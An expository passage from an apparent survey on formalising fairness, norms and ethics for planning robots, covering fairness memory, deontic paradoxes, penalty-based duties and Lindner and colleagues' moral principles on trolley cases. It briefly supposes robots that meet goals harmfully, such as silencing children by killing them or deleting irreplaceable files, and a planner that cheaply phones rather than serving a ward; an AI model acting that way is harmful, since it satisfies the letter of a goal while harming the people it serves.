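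The researchers' method, FairQCM, generates extra training examples from each step. Whether a customer turns up doesn't depend on how many doughnuts anyone has had, so the program can calculate what its reward would have been if the earlier counts had been different. Over ten runs, FairQCM achieved higher Nash welfare than the other learning methods. A neural network that learned its own summary of the past adapted faster to avoid wasting doughnuts.

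In another simulation, a bank makes loans to four people in two groups over 40 steps. Members of group A start with a 50 per cent chance of repaying and members of group B with 90 per cent. The fairness score is the difference between the numbers of loans the two groups have received, multiplied by −1. The bank must also make a profit of at least 10 per cent. All the methods reached the profit target, and FairQCM again had the best fairness scores.

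The experiments show that a suitable memory helps a program learn to do well on a given fairness score, but they don't test whether the score is a good one. In the lending simulation, each default lowers the borrower's credit score, and members of group A are at first more likely to default. Equal numbers of loans could therefore harm group A more often and still earn a perfect fairness score. Alamdari and colleagues leave the choice of criteria to domain experts.

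### Aims without a last state

Some aims have no natural end. A hospital, for example, wants its wards to have medicine for as long as it stays open. Kabanza and Thiébaux (2005), in *Search control in planning for temporally extended goals*, consider goals such as achieving a condition whenever some fact becomes true. A robot that must restock a ward whenever its supply runs low has a new state to reach each time, and it may repeat the same cycle indefinitely.

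For such aims, planners can use infinite trajectories. "Always eventually at ward A" then means that the robot visits A infinitely often, rather than that it ends there, since an infinite trajectory has no last state. An infinite plan can still have a finite description, since the robot can repeat a loop forever, such as from the store to A, then to B and back to the store.

Each infinite trajectory still either satisfies the formula or doesn't, but it may never be possible to find out which. If the rule is never to enter the isolation room, the hospital can discover that the robot has broken it, but can never establish that the robot has fulfilled it. Observation can neither confirm nor refute "always eventually at ward A", because a robot that has stayed away for a year may still come back, and one that came yesterday may never come again. The formula also allows ever longer waits between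 visits, such as visits on day 1, day 10, day 100 and so on. A requirement to visit at least once every three days is more useful, because the hospital can tell when the robot has broken it.

Infinite trajectories cause problems for scores as well. Fainekos and Pappas warn that their logic cannot express what a signal tends towards. A signal that falls towards 0 without reaching it never satisfies "eventually 0 or below", but its score is 0, which by their rules leaves open whether the formula is satisfied. Alamdari and colleagues define the fairness of an infinite history as the limit of its score over longer and longer periods, if that limit exists. If the robot alternates between the wards forever, the average gap approaches 0.5, which gives the schedule a definite score. Long-term fairness gives it none, because it depends on the latest gap, which keeps switching between 1 and 0 and so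 has no limit.

Memory is another problem, because the total number of deliveries keeps growing. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose to let old deliveries gradually lose weight. Each day, the program multiplies a ward's previous total by a number γ between 0 and 1 and adds the new delivery, if there is one:

new total = γ × old total + today's delivery.

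With γ = 0.9, the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, however long the robot works, and a delivery's weight halves for about every 6.6 days it lies in the future. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 100 and the weight halves about every 69 days.

They tested this in a simulation with ten recipients, two of whom could nearly always make better use of the resources. A program that stored full totals learned to allocate fairly over periods of up to 500 steps, but over 10,000 steps it did no better than a program with no memory. Programs that discounted the past could learn to allocate fairly over periods of every length tested. Part of the problem may be that totals grow even when everyone gets the same. In the lending simulation, FairQCM stored only how far one group was ahead of the other, which stays small as long as the bank treats the groups equally.

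Kumar and Yeoh also argue that people give less weight to the distant past when they judge fairness, and that perfect memory can overcompensate. If ward B opens ten days after ward A, a robot that tries to equalise the totals may serve only B for the next ten days, although B had no patients to neglect before it opened. But discounting works the same way if B was open all along and the robot ignored it. With γ = 0.9, a delivery from 20 days ago has only about an eighth of its original weight, so most of ward B's claim to catch up would be gone within three weeks, even if nobody had made up for the neglect. Kumar and Yeoh acknowledge that a full record is especially relevant in long-term healthcare and education funding, where it is crucial to address past inequalities.

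## Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

Forbidding the robot to enter the isolation room is different from giving it the goal of staying out. Once the robot has entered, it can no longer fulfil that goal, but the prohibition still applies. The robot has violated it and would violate it again by going back in. The hospital may also have rules about what the robot must do after a violation, such as washing before it visits a ward.

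A modeller can represent a norm as part of the planner's goal, as a ban on actions or states, or as a penalty for violations. The choice affects the result mainly when complying is difficult or impossible.

### Goal, ban or penalty

The modeller adds the condition served(B) to the goal to represent an obligation to serve ward B, and the fact kept, as before, to represent the prohibition on entering the room. A course of action that violates either norm is then not a plan.

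A ban removes the forbidden actions or states from the model, so the planner never considers them. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, call such an agent "regimented", because it has no choice about complying. A ban suits prohibitions better than obligations, because failing to deliver medicine to ward B isn't an action the modeller can delete. If the delivery is due by noon, though, the modeller can ban every state in which it is past noon and the ward has no medicine.

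A penalty works like the PDDL preference for avoiding the room, which the robot can violate at a price.

Suppose building work closes every route to ward B except the one from ward A through the isolation room. Both wards must receive their medicine, and serving A and then B now costs 2 + 2 = 4.

| Encoding of "never enter the room" | Result |
|---|---|
| Part of the goal | no plan |
| Ban on moves into the room | no plan |
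| Penalty of 3 for entering | serve A, then B through the room, for 4 + 3 = 7 |

If the robot could carry a dangerous infection out of the room, "no plan" is the right answer. If the rule only protects the patient's sleep, the hospital may prefer the plan with a cost of 7. Writing the rule as a goal or as a ban gives the same answer here, but the goal keeps more information in the model. With a ban, the planner can't distinguish a forbidden door from a wall. With a goal, the hospital can remove `kept` and see what the robot could achieve by breaking the rule.

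### Why a permission is different

Suppose the hospital permits the robot to use the staff lift. If the modeller adds "the robot has used the lift" to the goal, the robot has to use it. Adding "the robot has used the lift or it hasn't" has no effect, because every state satisfies it. The modeller has nothing to ban or penalise either, because the robot can neither fulfil nor violate a permission.

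Planning systems therefore tend to leave permissions implicit. In Shams and colleagues' model, every norm is an obligation or a prohibition, and anything not prohibited is permitted. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, treat permissions in a similar way. Their program infers norms from observations of agents that always comply. Anything the agents do every time they carry out a task may be obligatory. Anything they avoid that another plan for the same purpose would have included may be forbidden. The program removes anything they do only some of the time from both the possible obligations and the possible prohibitions.

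Explicit permissions can still matter, for example as exceptions. If robots may not use the staff lift except when they carry urgent medicine, the modeller can restrict the ban to other trips, so the permission needs no separate condition. If robots may use only equipment that someone has cleared for them, each permission adds an action to the model. An explicit permission to use a lift would also conflict with a manager's later ban on robots using any lift, whereas the mere absence of a rule would not.

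We could also treat a permission as a claim about the set of acceptable plans. Using the lift is permitted if at least one plan that violates no norm uses it. To check this, the modeller can temporarily add "has used the lift" to the goal and see whether the planner finds a plan. But the test also fails when the lift breaks down, because no plan can use it then, even though the hospital has not withdrawn its permission.

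### Chisholm's puzzle

Obligations cause a different problem when the robot doesn't fulfil them. A contrary-to-duty obligation applies once someone has violated another obligation, as when a person who has hurt a friend ought to apologise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, Roderick Chisholm was one of the first philosophers to discuss the puzzle that such obligations create, in 1963. His example concerned someone who ought to help his neighbours and to tell them that he is coming, but who ought not to tell them if he isn't going to help. In the delivery task, the puzzle could look like this:

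1. The robot ought to serve ward B.
2. It ought to be that if the robot serves B, it does not phone to cancel.
3. If the robot does not serve B, it ought to phone to cancel.
4. The robot does not serve B.

These sentences seem consistent. The first three could be a hospital's instructions, and the fourth could describe what happens on a bad afternoon.

Standard deontic logic, the usual starting point for formal work on obligation, treats them as contradictory. It divides possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, into ideal ones and others. "It ought to be that φ", written Oφ, is true if φ is true in every ideal world. A permission requires φ to be true in at least one of them. Write *s* for "the robot serves B" and *c* for "the robot phones to cancel". The four sentences become:

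1. O*s*
2. O(*s* → ¬*c*)
3. ¬*s* → O*c*
4. ¬*s*

The first formula means that the robot serves B in every ideal world. The second means that it doesn't phone in any ideal world where it serves B, so it doesn't phone in any ideal world, which gives O¬*c*. The third and fourth formulas together give O*c*, so the robot phones in every ideal world. O¬*c* and O*c* can both hold only if there are no ideal worlds, as *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016) points out for conflicting obligations in general. But standard deontic logic assumes that there is at least one, which produces the contradiction.

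Dropping this assumption removes the contradiction but makes the result worse. If there are no ideal worlds, any statement is true in all of them. The robot would therefore be obliged both to take and not to take every action, including blocking the doorway.

Either conditional sentence could be written differently, but it would then follow from the other sentences, whereas the hospital's instruction clearly adds something to them. If the second becomes *s* → O¬*c*, with the "if" outside the obligation, it follows from ¬*s* alone, because a conditional of this kind is true whenever its first part is false. If the third becomes O(¬*s* → *c*), it follows from O*s*. The robot always serves B in the ideal worlds, so "if it does not serve B, it phones" is true there, and so is "if it does not serve B, it wakes every patient".

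In the version with *s* → O¬*c*, O*s* and O*c* are both true, so the robot ought to serve ward B and also phone to cancel. These obligations are logically consistent, but no hospital would want the robot to do both.

### Ranking the worlds

Dividing worlds into ideal ones and others is much like a planner's dividing states into goal states and others. If the goal is for the robot to serve B without phoning, then once it has failed to serve B, phoning and staying silent count as equal failures, even though the ward would much rather get the call.

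Bengt Hansson proposed in 1969 that worlds be ordered by preference, which Spohn (1975) examines in *An Analysis of Hansson's Dyadic Deontic Logic*. The basic notion is then conditional obligation, O(φ/ψ), read as "it ought to be that φ, given ψ". It is true if φ is true in the best of the worlds where ψ is true. David Lewis gives the example of a robbery in *Semantic analyses for dyadic deontic logic*. You ought not to be robbed at all, so you ought not to be robbed and then helped. But given that you have been robbed, you ought to be helped, because the worlds where you are helped include "the best of a bad lot".

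One suitable ranking for the delivery task is:

| Place | Ward B | Phone call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | served | no |
| 2 | served | yes |
| 3 | not served | yes |
| 4 | not served | no |

The robot serves B in the best outcome, so it ought to serve B. If it serves B, the best outcome is the one without a call, and if it doesn't, the best is the one with a call. All three instructions hold, and none conflicts with the fact that the robot does not serve B. But they don't determine the whole ranking. A hospital that finds false cancellations very disruptive could rank "served, with a call" last without changing any of the instructions.

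Goble (2003) shows in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I* that unconditional obligations still obey the rules of standard deontic logic under a ranking of worlds, provided the ranking is transitive and compares every pair of worlds.

It still isn't clear what the robot ought to do now. It ought to phone given that it doesn't serve B, and it doesn't serve B. If we conclude from this that it ought to phone, the contradiction returns, because the best world overall contains no call. According to *On Chisholm's paradox* (1973), the obvious lesson of the puzzle is that what we ought to do depends on the best world we can "get to" from this one.

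A planner can make this precise by computing which states the robot can still reach. The best reachable outcome is to serve the ward without phoning as long as some route to B is open, and to phone if all routes close.

But suppose the robot could still go to B, and its controller has decided not to send it. The best reachable outcome is still to serve B, yet someone there might reasonably expect a call. The logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones deal with such cases by distinguishing ideal obligations, which depend on what remains possible whatever anyone decides, from actual obligations, which take the decision as fixed. The robot's ideal obligation is to serve B and not phone, but its actual obligation is to phone.

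The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the robot cannot follow both obligations. It suggests that they are of the same kind but in force at different times. The robot ought to serve B while that is possible, and to phone once it is settled that it won't serve B. This seems closer to how people use the word "ought". A hospital would need to decide when this counts as settled, because if the robot phones only when the last route has closed, it may be too late for the ward to get its medicine elsewhere.

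### The goal "served or phoned"

A modeller who wants to keep a single required goal might try "ward B is served or the robot has phoned". This goal rules out leaving B unserved without phoning, but serving B and phoning satisfy it equally well. After the robot has served A, serving B would add 4 to the plan's cost and phoning only 1, so a planner that minimises cost would always phone, even with every route open.

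The same disjunction causes trouble in deontic logic. If the robot serves B in every ideal world, then it serves B or phones in every ideal world. Standard deontic logic therefore derives an obligation to serve or phone from the obligation to serve, although the robot could apparently comply with the derived obligation just by phoning. This is Ross's paradox, and Pardo and Straßer (2024), in *The Goal after Tomorrow*, note that many contemporary systems reject the inference. In the logic, a robot that phones instead of serving B still violates the original obligation, whereas a planner whose only goal is the disjunction no longer represents that obligation.

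Two yes-or-no tests in a fixed order work better. The planner first looks for a plan that serves B. If there is none, it looks for one in which the robot phones. Together, the tests give three grades: served, phoned and neither. Because serving B comes first, the robot will go to B whenever a plan exists, however much time or energy that takes.

### Pricing the duties

Penalties let the hospital take costs into account. Suppose the robot has just served ward A. Going on to B costs 4 and phoning costs 1. If the robot doesn't serve B, it incurs a penalty *p*, and if it doesn't phone either, it incurs a further penalty *q*.

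| Choice | Total | *p* = 5, *q* = 2 | *p* = 2, *q* = 2 | *p* = 5, *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Phone | 1 + *p* | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Neither | *p* + *q* | 7 | 4 | 5.5 |

The hospital wants serving to have the lowest total, then phoning, then doing neither. Serving beats phoning if 4 < 1 + *p*, so *p* must be above 3. Phoning beats doing neither if 1 + *p* < *p* + *q*, so *q* must be above 1. Setting *p* = 5 and *q* = 2 gives this order. If both penalties are 2, the robot skips ward B and phones.

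When *p* = 5 and *q* = 0.5, the robot serves B as it should, so nobody may notice that *q* is too low. If the routes to B then close, staying silent totals 5.5 and phoning totals 6, so the robot doesn't phone and leaves the ward waiting.

The second penalty applies exactly when "served or phoned" is false. The disjunction that failed as the only goal therefore works as one of two soft goals, and the other rewards the robot for serving B. Keyder and Geffner's translation can turn both into costs. Serving B and phoning as well needs no penalty, because that would cost 5 and the planner already prefers to serve without phoning. If phoning had no cost, the instruction not to phone would need its own penalty.

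The two duties also affect each other. Without the duty to phone, the robot would go to B only if *p* were above 4. With that duty and *q* above 1, it goes if *p* is above 3, because skipping B saves only 3 when the robot has to make a call instead.

The right penalties also depend on the building. If a closed corridor raises the cost of the trip from A to B to 7, then with *p* = 5 and *q* = 2, serving totals 7 and phoning totals 6. The robot now phones, even though ward B is as important to the hospital as before.

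### Whether a duty with a price is still a duty

One may object that a penalty makes a duty optional, because the robot can accept the penalty instead. A driver who pays a speeding fine has broken the law, unlike one who pays a toll, but a planner that adds up costs treats the two alike if the amounts are the same.

*The Formalization of Practical Reasoning* (Thomason, 2016) describes a person who reasons like such a planner. A senior official in a state highway department wants to join an engineering firm, but state law requires him to wait a year before taking a position with a firm that does business with the department. In Thomason's account, a lawyer advises him that he would almost certainly be prosecuted if he joined as an executive, but that a successful prosecution would be unlikely if he worked as a consultant for similar pay. He becomes a consultant. Thomason comments that the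 official may have weighed ethical considerations on a par with salary, and clearly did not treat ethical prohibitions as overriding. The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers judged his conduct unethical.

The official's decision seems wrong partly because he responded to the likely punishment rather than to the reason for the law, which is presumably to stop officials from favouring their future employers. If there had been no chance of prosecution, nothing in his calculation would have counted against taking the job. Likewise, a robot that serves B only because *p* is above 3 has no other reason to serve B.

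The best reply is that a duty can have both a penalty and a separate record of whether the robot fulfilled it. The penalty determines how much the duty counts when the planner has to choose. A plan can then have the lowest total and still contain a violation. Unlike a toll, this leaves a record that the hospital can act on, for instance by sending another robot to B or apologising to the ward.

Comparing duties is also hard to avoid, because when two duties conflict, the robot has to violate one. Most people, for example, would break a promise to meet for lunch if someone needed urgent help. Shams and colleagues argue that an agent may be better off violating a norm if complying would prevent it from achieving an important goal or complying with a more important norm.

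A penalty for violating duties doesn't have to make them negotiable for convenience either. If the hospital thinks that no saving in travel could justify leaving out ward B, it can set *p* higher than any saving the robot could make. Or the planner can compare violations first and use travel only to choose between plans with the same violations. The robot could then violate one duty to fulfil another, but never to shorten its trip.

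But this reply doesn't work if the planner reports only a total, because the hospital couldn't tell whether a total of 6 came from a long trip or from a violation.

### Norms with deadlines

Shams and colleagues' model keeps such a record. It extends STRIPS with actions that take time, several goals that each have a worth, and norms. A norm consists of:

- its type, obligation or prohibition;
- the action that activates it;
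- the action that it requires or forbids;
- a deadline, counted from the end of the activating action;
- a penalty for violating it.

One example is a program that helps people respond to an earthquake. After detecting a shock, they must not build a shelter for three units of time, with a penalty of 5 for violations. After detecting poison in the water, they must stop the water supply within two units, with a penalty of 10 for failing to do so. If they start checking for a shock at time 3 and the check takes one unit, the ban on building lasts from time 4 until just before time 7. They would violate it by starting to build at time 6, but not at time 7.

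The model has a second version of each norm, which counts an action only if it starts and ends within the period. Building a shelter, for example, takes four time units, so under this version nobody could violate a three-unit ban on building one.

The deadline lets the planner determine whether an obligation has been fulfilled or violated. Without one, a robot that hasn't served ward B could always do so later, so no finite course of action would violate the obligation. Shams and colleagues assume that all deadlines expire before the plan ends, so the plan either complies with or violates each norm it activates. Stopping the water one time unit late therefore incurs the same penalty as never stopping it.

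The utility of a plan is the worth of the goals it achieves minus the penalties for the norms it violates. In the example, running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a camp for survivors is worth 18. The planner finds three plans:

| Goals achieved | Violations | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | none | 25 |
| Hospital and camp | shelter ban, twice | 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33 |
| Hospital and camp | none | 25 + 18 = 43 |

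The agent chooses the plan worth 43. If that plan were unavailable, it would twice break the ban on building rather than give up the camp. Whether this is acceptable depends on why the ban exists. If the building could collapse on the survivors in an aftershock, a penalty of 5 is probably too low.

A goal in this model counts as achieved if it holds at any moment during the plan. The hospital needs water, but a plan that supplies water and later cuts it off because of poison still scores the full 25.

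The duty to phone doesn't fit the model directly, because only an action can activate a norm, and failing to serve ward B isn't an action. A duty to wash after entering a forbidden room would fit, because entering is an action. Shams and colleagues suggest extending their norms from actions to states, so that "noon has passed and B has no medicine" could activate the duty to phone.

### Deriving goals from norms before acting

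In the models described so far, the planner receives its goals and norms separately. Pardo and Straßer instead derive the goals from the norms. They write a norm as a pair (*x*, *y*), meaning that if *x* is true, *y* is a goal. Their norms include desires as well as obligations.

Their example is someone who wants to meet a friend at a party and believes that people at parties ought to bring snacks. The shops will close before this person arrives. At home, the person's only goal is to meet the friend, because the duty to bring snacks applies only to people at the party. An agent that works out its present goals, then plans and acts on them, may therefore go straight to the party, where it acquires the goal of having snacks but can no longer achieve it.

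Pardo and Straßer's planners simulate a plan before the agent carries it out and determine which goals the agent would have afterwards. A plan is a solution if its final state *s* satisfies β(*s*), the set of goals the agent has in *s*. Going straight to the party fails this test, because the agent would arrive with the goal of having snacks but without any. Buying snacks first and then going passes it. In classical planning, β(*s*) is the same in every state.

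Looking ahead can also change which orders an agent follows. In a puzzle that Pardo and Straßer discuss, a captain orders a corporal to turn on the heating in winter, a major orders him to keep the window closed in winter, and a colonel orders him to open the window whenever the heating is on. The colonel has the highest rank and the captain the lowest. While the heating is off, the colonel's order doesn't apply, so under one simple method of deriving goals, the corporal's goals are to turn on the heating and keep the window closed. But once the heating is on, keeping the window closed violates the colonel's order. Most of Pardo and Straßer's planners use the same method but detect this conflict in advance, and they finish with the heating on and the window open.

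Pardo and Straßer apply their approach to Chisholm's puzzle by adding a desire not to help the neighbours, which conflicts with the duty to help. If the duty ranks higher, the plan is to tell the neighbours and then help them. If the desire ranks higher, the plan is to do neither. Both results are sensible, and ranking the norms avoids having to assign them numbers. But when the desire ranks higher, the duty to help no longer generates a goal, so the final state passes the fulfilled-or-not test as fully as if the duty had never existed. Pardo and Straßer themselves hold that an evaluation of a plan should include the norms it violates. A hospital that used this method would also have to check the plan against the original list of norms.

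They prove that, under the simplest way of deriving goals, a state passes the test exactly when it violates none of the norms. The party norm then becomes the condition "not at the party, or has snacks", which a planner could test like any other. They doubt that a similar translation would be practical for logics that handle complicated conflicts between norms.

### Beyond duty

Suppose the robot must bring ward B its medicine by noon. It does so, and also brings a patient the reading glasses she left in another ward. Bringing the glasses was good but not required. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory.

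A yes-or-no test cannot account for the glasses, because the delivery fulfils the duty with or without them. Standard deontic logic has the same difficulty. If the robot brings the glasses in every ideal world, bringing them is obligatory. If it brings them in only some, bringing them is optional, like taking the lift instead of the ramp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* lists a related problem, Urmson's puzzle, among the things the logic cannot express. The puzzle is that an act can be optional without being a matter of indifference.

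Bengt Hansson's ranking puts the outcome with the glasses above the one without them, but it then goes too far. What ought to be the case is whatever is true in the best worlds, so bringing the glasses becomes a duty after all. To avoid this, the line between fulfilling a duty and violating it has to be somewhere below the top of the ranking:

| Outcome for ward B | Grade |
|---|---|
| Medicine by noon, and the glasses | beyond duty |
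| Medicine by noon | duty fulfilled |
| No medicine, but a call | duty to serve violated, duty to phone fulfilled |
| No medicine and no call | both duties violated |

This is consistent with a principle that Sven Ove Hansson proposes in *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics* (2002), that whatever is better than something permitted is also permitted. If the robot may deliver the medicine without the glasses, it may also deliver it with them, but the principle does not require it to.

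A soft goal can encourage a robot to do more than its duty, but bonuses and penalties alone don't distinguish optional acts from required ones. Suppose fetching the glasses has an action cost of 1. Whether the hospital gives a bonus of 2 for bringing them or imposes a penalty of 2 for leaving them behind, the robot does better by 1 if it fetches them, so it makes the same choice. But leaving them behind violates a duty only under the penalty scheme, and only if the penalty stands for a norm. To preserve this difference, the hospital needs a list of violated norms as well as the total.

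## Harm, means and side effects

A household robot whose goal is that the children are quiet could achieve it by killing them. The final state would satisfy the goal, so by the classical test this plan is as good as reading them a story. A prohibition on killing would exclude the plan, but only if someone had foreseen the need for it and added it.

This result follows because, under the fulfilled-or-not assumption, nothing unlisted matters and only the final state counts. Adding "the children are alive" to the goal rules out killing them, but a robot that frightens them into silence still succeeds. To judge whether the robot has done wrong, we would want to know what it did, what purpose the harm served and what would have happened otherwise. A list of facts about the final state usually omits all of this.

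### Moral values for actions and facts

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) defines six ethical principles that a program can use to judge a finished plan. They apply to the whole plan because an action that temporarily makes things worse may be necessary for a much better result.

Their planning tasks are slightly richer than the delivery task. An action's effect can depend on the state. For example, pulling a lever moves it left if it was on the right and right if it was on the left. Some changes, such as a tram rolling forward, also happen at fixed times whatever the agent does.

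A function *u* then gives a number to each of the agent's actions and to each fact. The number is negative if the action or fact is morally bad, positive if it is good, and 0 if it is indifferent. The value of a state *s*, written *u*(*s*), is the sum of the numbers for all the facts true in it. An action's number need not match those of its effects, so a modeller can class lying as bad even if a particular lie has only good effects.

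Lindner and colleagues test the principles on two versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment that goes back to the philosopher Philippa Foot. In the switch case, a runaway tram is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a big man off a bridge. His body will stop the tram, but he will die.

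The goal in both cases is that the five are alive. Their being alive has the value 5, and their being dead has the value −5. For the one man, the values are 1 and −1. Pulling the lever has the value 0, and pushing the man has the value −1.

| Choice | The five | The one | Value of the final state | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | alive | dead | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0 |
| Push the man | alive | dead | 5 − 1 = 4 | −1 |
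| Do nothing, in either case | dead | alive | 1 − 5 = −4 | none |

Pulling and pushing both achieve the goal, and their final states have the same value. Yet many people think the bystander may pull the lever but may not push the man.

### Six principles

The principles permit a plan under the following conditions:

- Deontological: no action in the plan has a negative value.
- Utilitarian: the agent could not have reached any state with a higher value than the plan's final state.
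- Do no harm: for each bad fact in the final state, leaving out parts of the plan would not have avoided it.
- Asimovian: for each bad fact in the final state, no other course of action would have avoided it.
- Do no instrumental harm: no bad fact in the final state is a means to the goal.
- Double effect: the plan satisfies the deontological and do-no-instrumental-harm principles, the goal contains at least one good fact and no bad ones, and the final state has a positive value.

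The Asimovian principle takes its name from the first law of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Applied to the two trolley cases, the principles permit the following:

| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | yes | no | yes |
| Utilitarian | yes | yes | no |
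| Do no harm | no | no | yes |
| Asimovian | no | no | no |
| Do no instrumental harm | yes | no | yes |
| Double effect | yes | no | not covered |

The Asimovian principle permits none of the bystander's choices, because each one leaves somebody dead whom another choice would have saved. The definition of double effect refers to the goal state that a plan reaches, so it doesn't cover doing nothing. If we applied its formula anyway, doing nothing would fail because the final state has the value −4. A bystander on the footbridge would then have no permissible choice, which is presumably not what defenders of double effect intend.

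Three principles match the common view that pulling is permissible and pushing is not, but for different reasons. The deontological principle distinguishes the cases only because the modeller gave pushing a value of −1. If pushing had the value 0, like pulling, this principle would permit both. The do-no-instrumental-harm principle would still forbid pushing, because the man's death would still be a means of saving the others. Double effect forbids pushing for both reasons.

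All six principles give yes-or-no verdicts, so harm and means fit the first part of the fulfilled-or-not assumption fairly well, but they conflict with the part that says only the final state counts. A modeller can get around this conflict for the deontological principle by adding a fact that any bad action deletes, like the fact kept for the isolation room. The do-no-harm and Asimovian principles compare the final state with those of other courses of action, so a record of what the robot did isn't enough to apply them.

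### Deleting part of a plan

The do-no-harm principle uses a counterfactual test of what would have happened if the agent had carried out only part of its plan. A program replaces some of the actions with empty actions, which change nothing, and works out the new final state. The plan is permissible if and only if every bad fact in the original final state also holds in the new one, whichever actions the program replaces.

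Deleting an action can leave a later action's preconditions unmet. A planner would normally reject the whole sequence, but for this test Lindner and colleagues let the program skip the later action and continue with the rest.

To find avoidable harm, the program has to compare the plan with versions that leave out only some of its actions, as well as with doing nothing. Suppose a cart is blocking a fire door when the robot arrives, and the robot moves the cart away and later pushes it back. If the program deletes both actions, the door is still blocked, so the plan seems to have made no difference. If it deletes only the second, the door ends up clear. The blocked door was therefore avoidable, and the plan is impermissible.

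To find out whether a harm was a means to the goal, the program deletes effects instead of actions. A fact is a means to part of the goal if deleting it from the effects of one or more actions would leave that part of the goal false at the end. In the switch case, if the man's death is deleted, the tram still goes down the side track and the five survive, so his death was a side effect. In the footbridge case, deleting the effect "the man is dead on the track" leaves him on the bridge and the tram kills the five, so his death was a means to saving them.

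An earlier version of the paper, by Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2018), shows why the order of events isn't enough to determine whether a fact is a means to an effect. In its example, a robot announces that it is tea time, which makes Bob and Alice want tea, and then serves Bob first and Alice second. Under Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's 2017 definition, a fact is a means to an effect if some action requires the fact and a later action produces the effect. Serving Bob requires that he wants tea, and the robot serves Alice later, so Bob's wanting tea would count as a means to Alice getting hers. The counterfactual test avoids this mistake because Alice gets tea even if Bob never wants any.

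The program has to try deleting every combination of the effect's occurrences. If a robot switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that somebody can see an object, deleting the light from either action alone leaves the object visible, so the program must delete both. But deleting every occurrence would be wrong for a switch that turns a lamp on and off. If the robot presses it twice, deleting the effects of both presses leaves the lamp in the same final state, while deleting only one changes it.

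The test can also give different results for two accurate descriptions of the same situation, as with Wellman and Doyle's raincoat. In the footbridge model, a single fact covers both the man's being on the track and his being dead, although his body stops the tram and his death plays no part in that. Suppose the modeller instead uses two facts, giving "on the track" the value 0 and "dead" the value −1. If the program deletes only the death, the man is still on the track and the five are still saved. The death is no longer a means, so the do-no-instrumental-harm principle now permits pushing him. Double effect still forbids it, but only because the push itself has a negative value.

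### How hard it is to check a plan

Lindner and colleagues prove that most of their principles are much harder to check than a classical goal:

| Principle | Complexity of checking a given plan |
|---|---|
| Deontological | polynomial time |
| Do no harm, do no instrumental harm, double effect | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian, Asimovian | PSPACE-complete |

For the deontological principle, the program only needs to look up the value of each action in the plan.

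A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly. Checking whether a plan satisfies the do-no-harm principle is in co-NP because one bad fact, together with the actions whose deletion would avoid it, proves a violation. Finding those actions may be hard, because a plan with 20 actions has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible selections. Lindner and colleagues prove that no method is likely to be fast in every case by translating a standard logic problem into this one. The logic problem is to decide whether a formula can be satisfied by making each of its variables true or false. Each variable becomes an action, and keeping or deleting the action stands for making the variable true or false. Some selection avoids the harm if and only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula.

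The utilitarian principle compares the plan with everything else the agent could have done, which makes it as hard to check as planning itself. The proof adds two actions to an arbitrary planning task. One is always available and produces a fact worth 1. The other is available only when the original goal holds and produces another fact worth 1. Everything else is worth 0. A plan containing only the first action has a value of 1, so it is impermissible if and only if the agent could have achieved a value of 2, which is possible exactly when the original task has a plan.

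These results are about judging an existing plan. In *Moral Planning*, a student project at Freiburg, Benninger (2018) describes and evaluates several ways to generate plans that satisfy the do-no-harm principle.

### Disagreement and uncertain outcomes

Four of the six principles permit pulling the lever and only one permits pushing the man. The principles aren't independent, so a vote among them isn't a sound way to judge a plan. Double effect includes two of the others, so a harmful means counts against a plan twice. Every plan that satisfies the Asimovian principle also satisfies the do-no-harm principle, because a harm that no course of action can avoid can't be avoided by shortening the plan. Adding another variant of an existing principle could change the result of the vote without adding any new moral consideration.

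Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), who developed a software library for this kind of reasoning, give other reasons for using several principles. A plan that satisfies several of them may be acceptable to more people, and if the principles conflict, the robot can hesitate or express uncertainty. In *Felix Lindner Publications*, Lindner summarises a pilot study with Hanna Stellmach in which 80 participants watched a video of a robot explaining a moral dilemma and its decision. The results suggest, however, that participants who didn't already know the dilemma blamed the robot more for the same action if it expressed uncertainty.

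The six principles assume that every action has one known outcome. Suppose the delivery robot's route past a bed has a 1 per cent chance of pulling out a patient's drip. If "do no harm" rules out every action that might cause harm, it forbids almost every trip. If it rules out only actions that actually cause harm, the robot can't determine whether a trip is permissible until it is over. The utilitarian principle can use expected utility, but it is less clear how to average over whether a harm was a means to an end.

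Another approach is to imagine each possible outcome and ask whether anyone could then object to the decision, given what was known when it was made. Suppose the robot has time to deliver either clean linen, which will certainly arrive, or an antidote, which has an even chance of arriving in time to save a patient. If it delivers the linen, someone could object that it gave up a chance to save a life. If it takes the antidote and arrives too late, the same person has less to object to, because the attempt was worth the known risk.

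This method can also accommodate several moral theories, since a plan can be checked for objections under each one. If fetching the antidote means breaking a promise to another ward, the plan may be objectionable under a theory that gives great weight to promises, even when the patient survives. The hospital doesn't have to first convert broken promises and lost lives into the same unit. But if every choice is open to some serious objection, the hospital still needs a way to decide which objections matter most.

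### Leaving things as they were

Weld and Etzioni (1994) consider more ordinary damage in *The First Law of Robotics*. One of their examples is a construction robot that repairs a pothole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy road. The other is a program that has to reduce disk usage and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. They considered giving the planner a utility function but wanted to avoid searching for the best plan, so they added two kinds of condition to classical planning.

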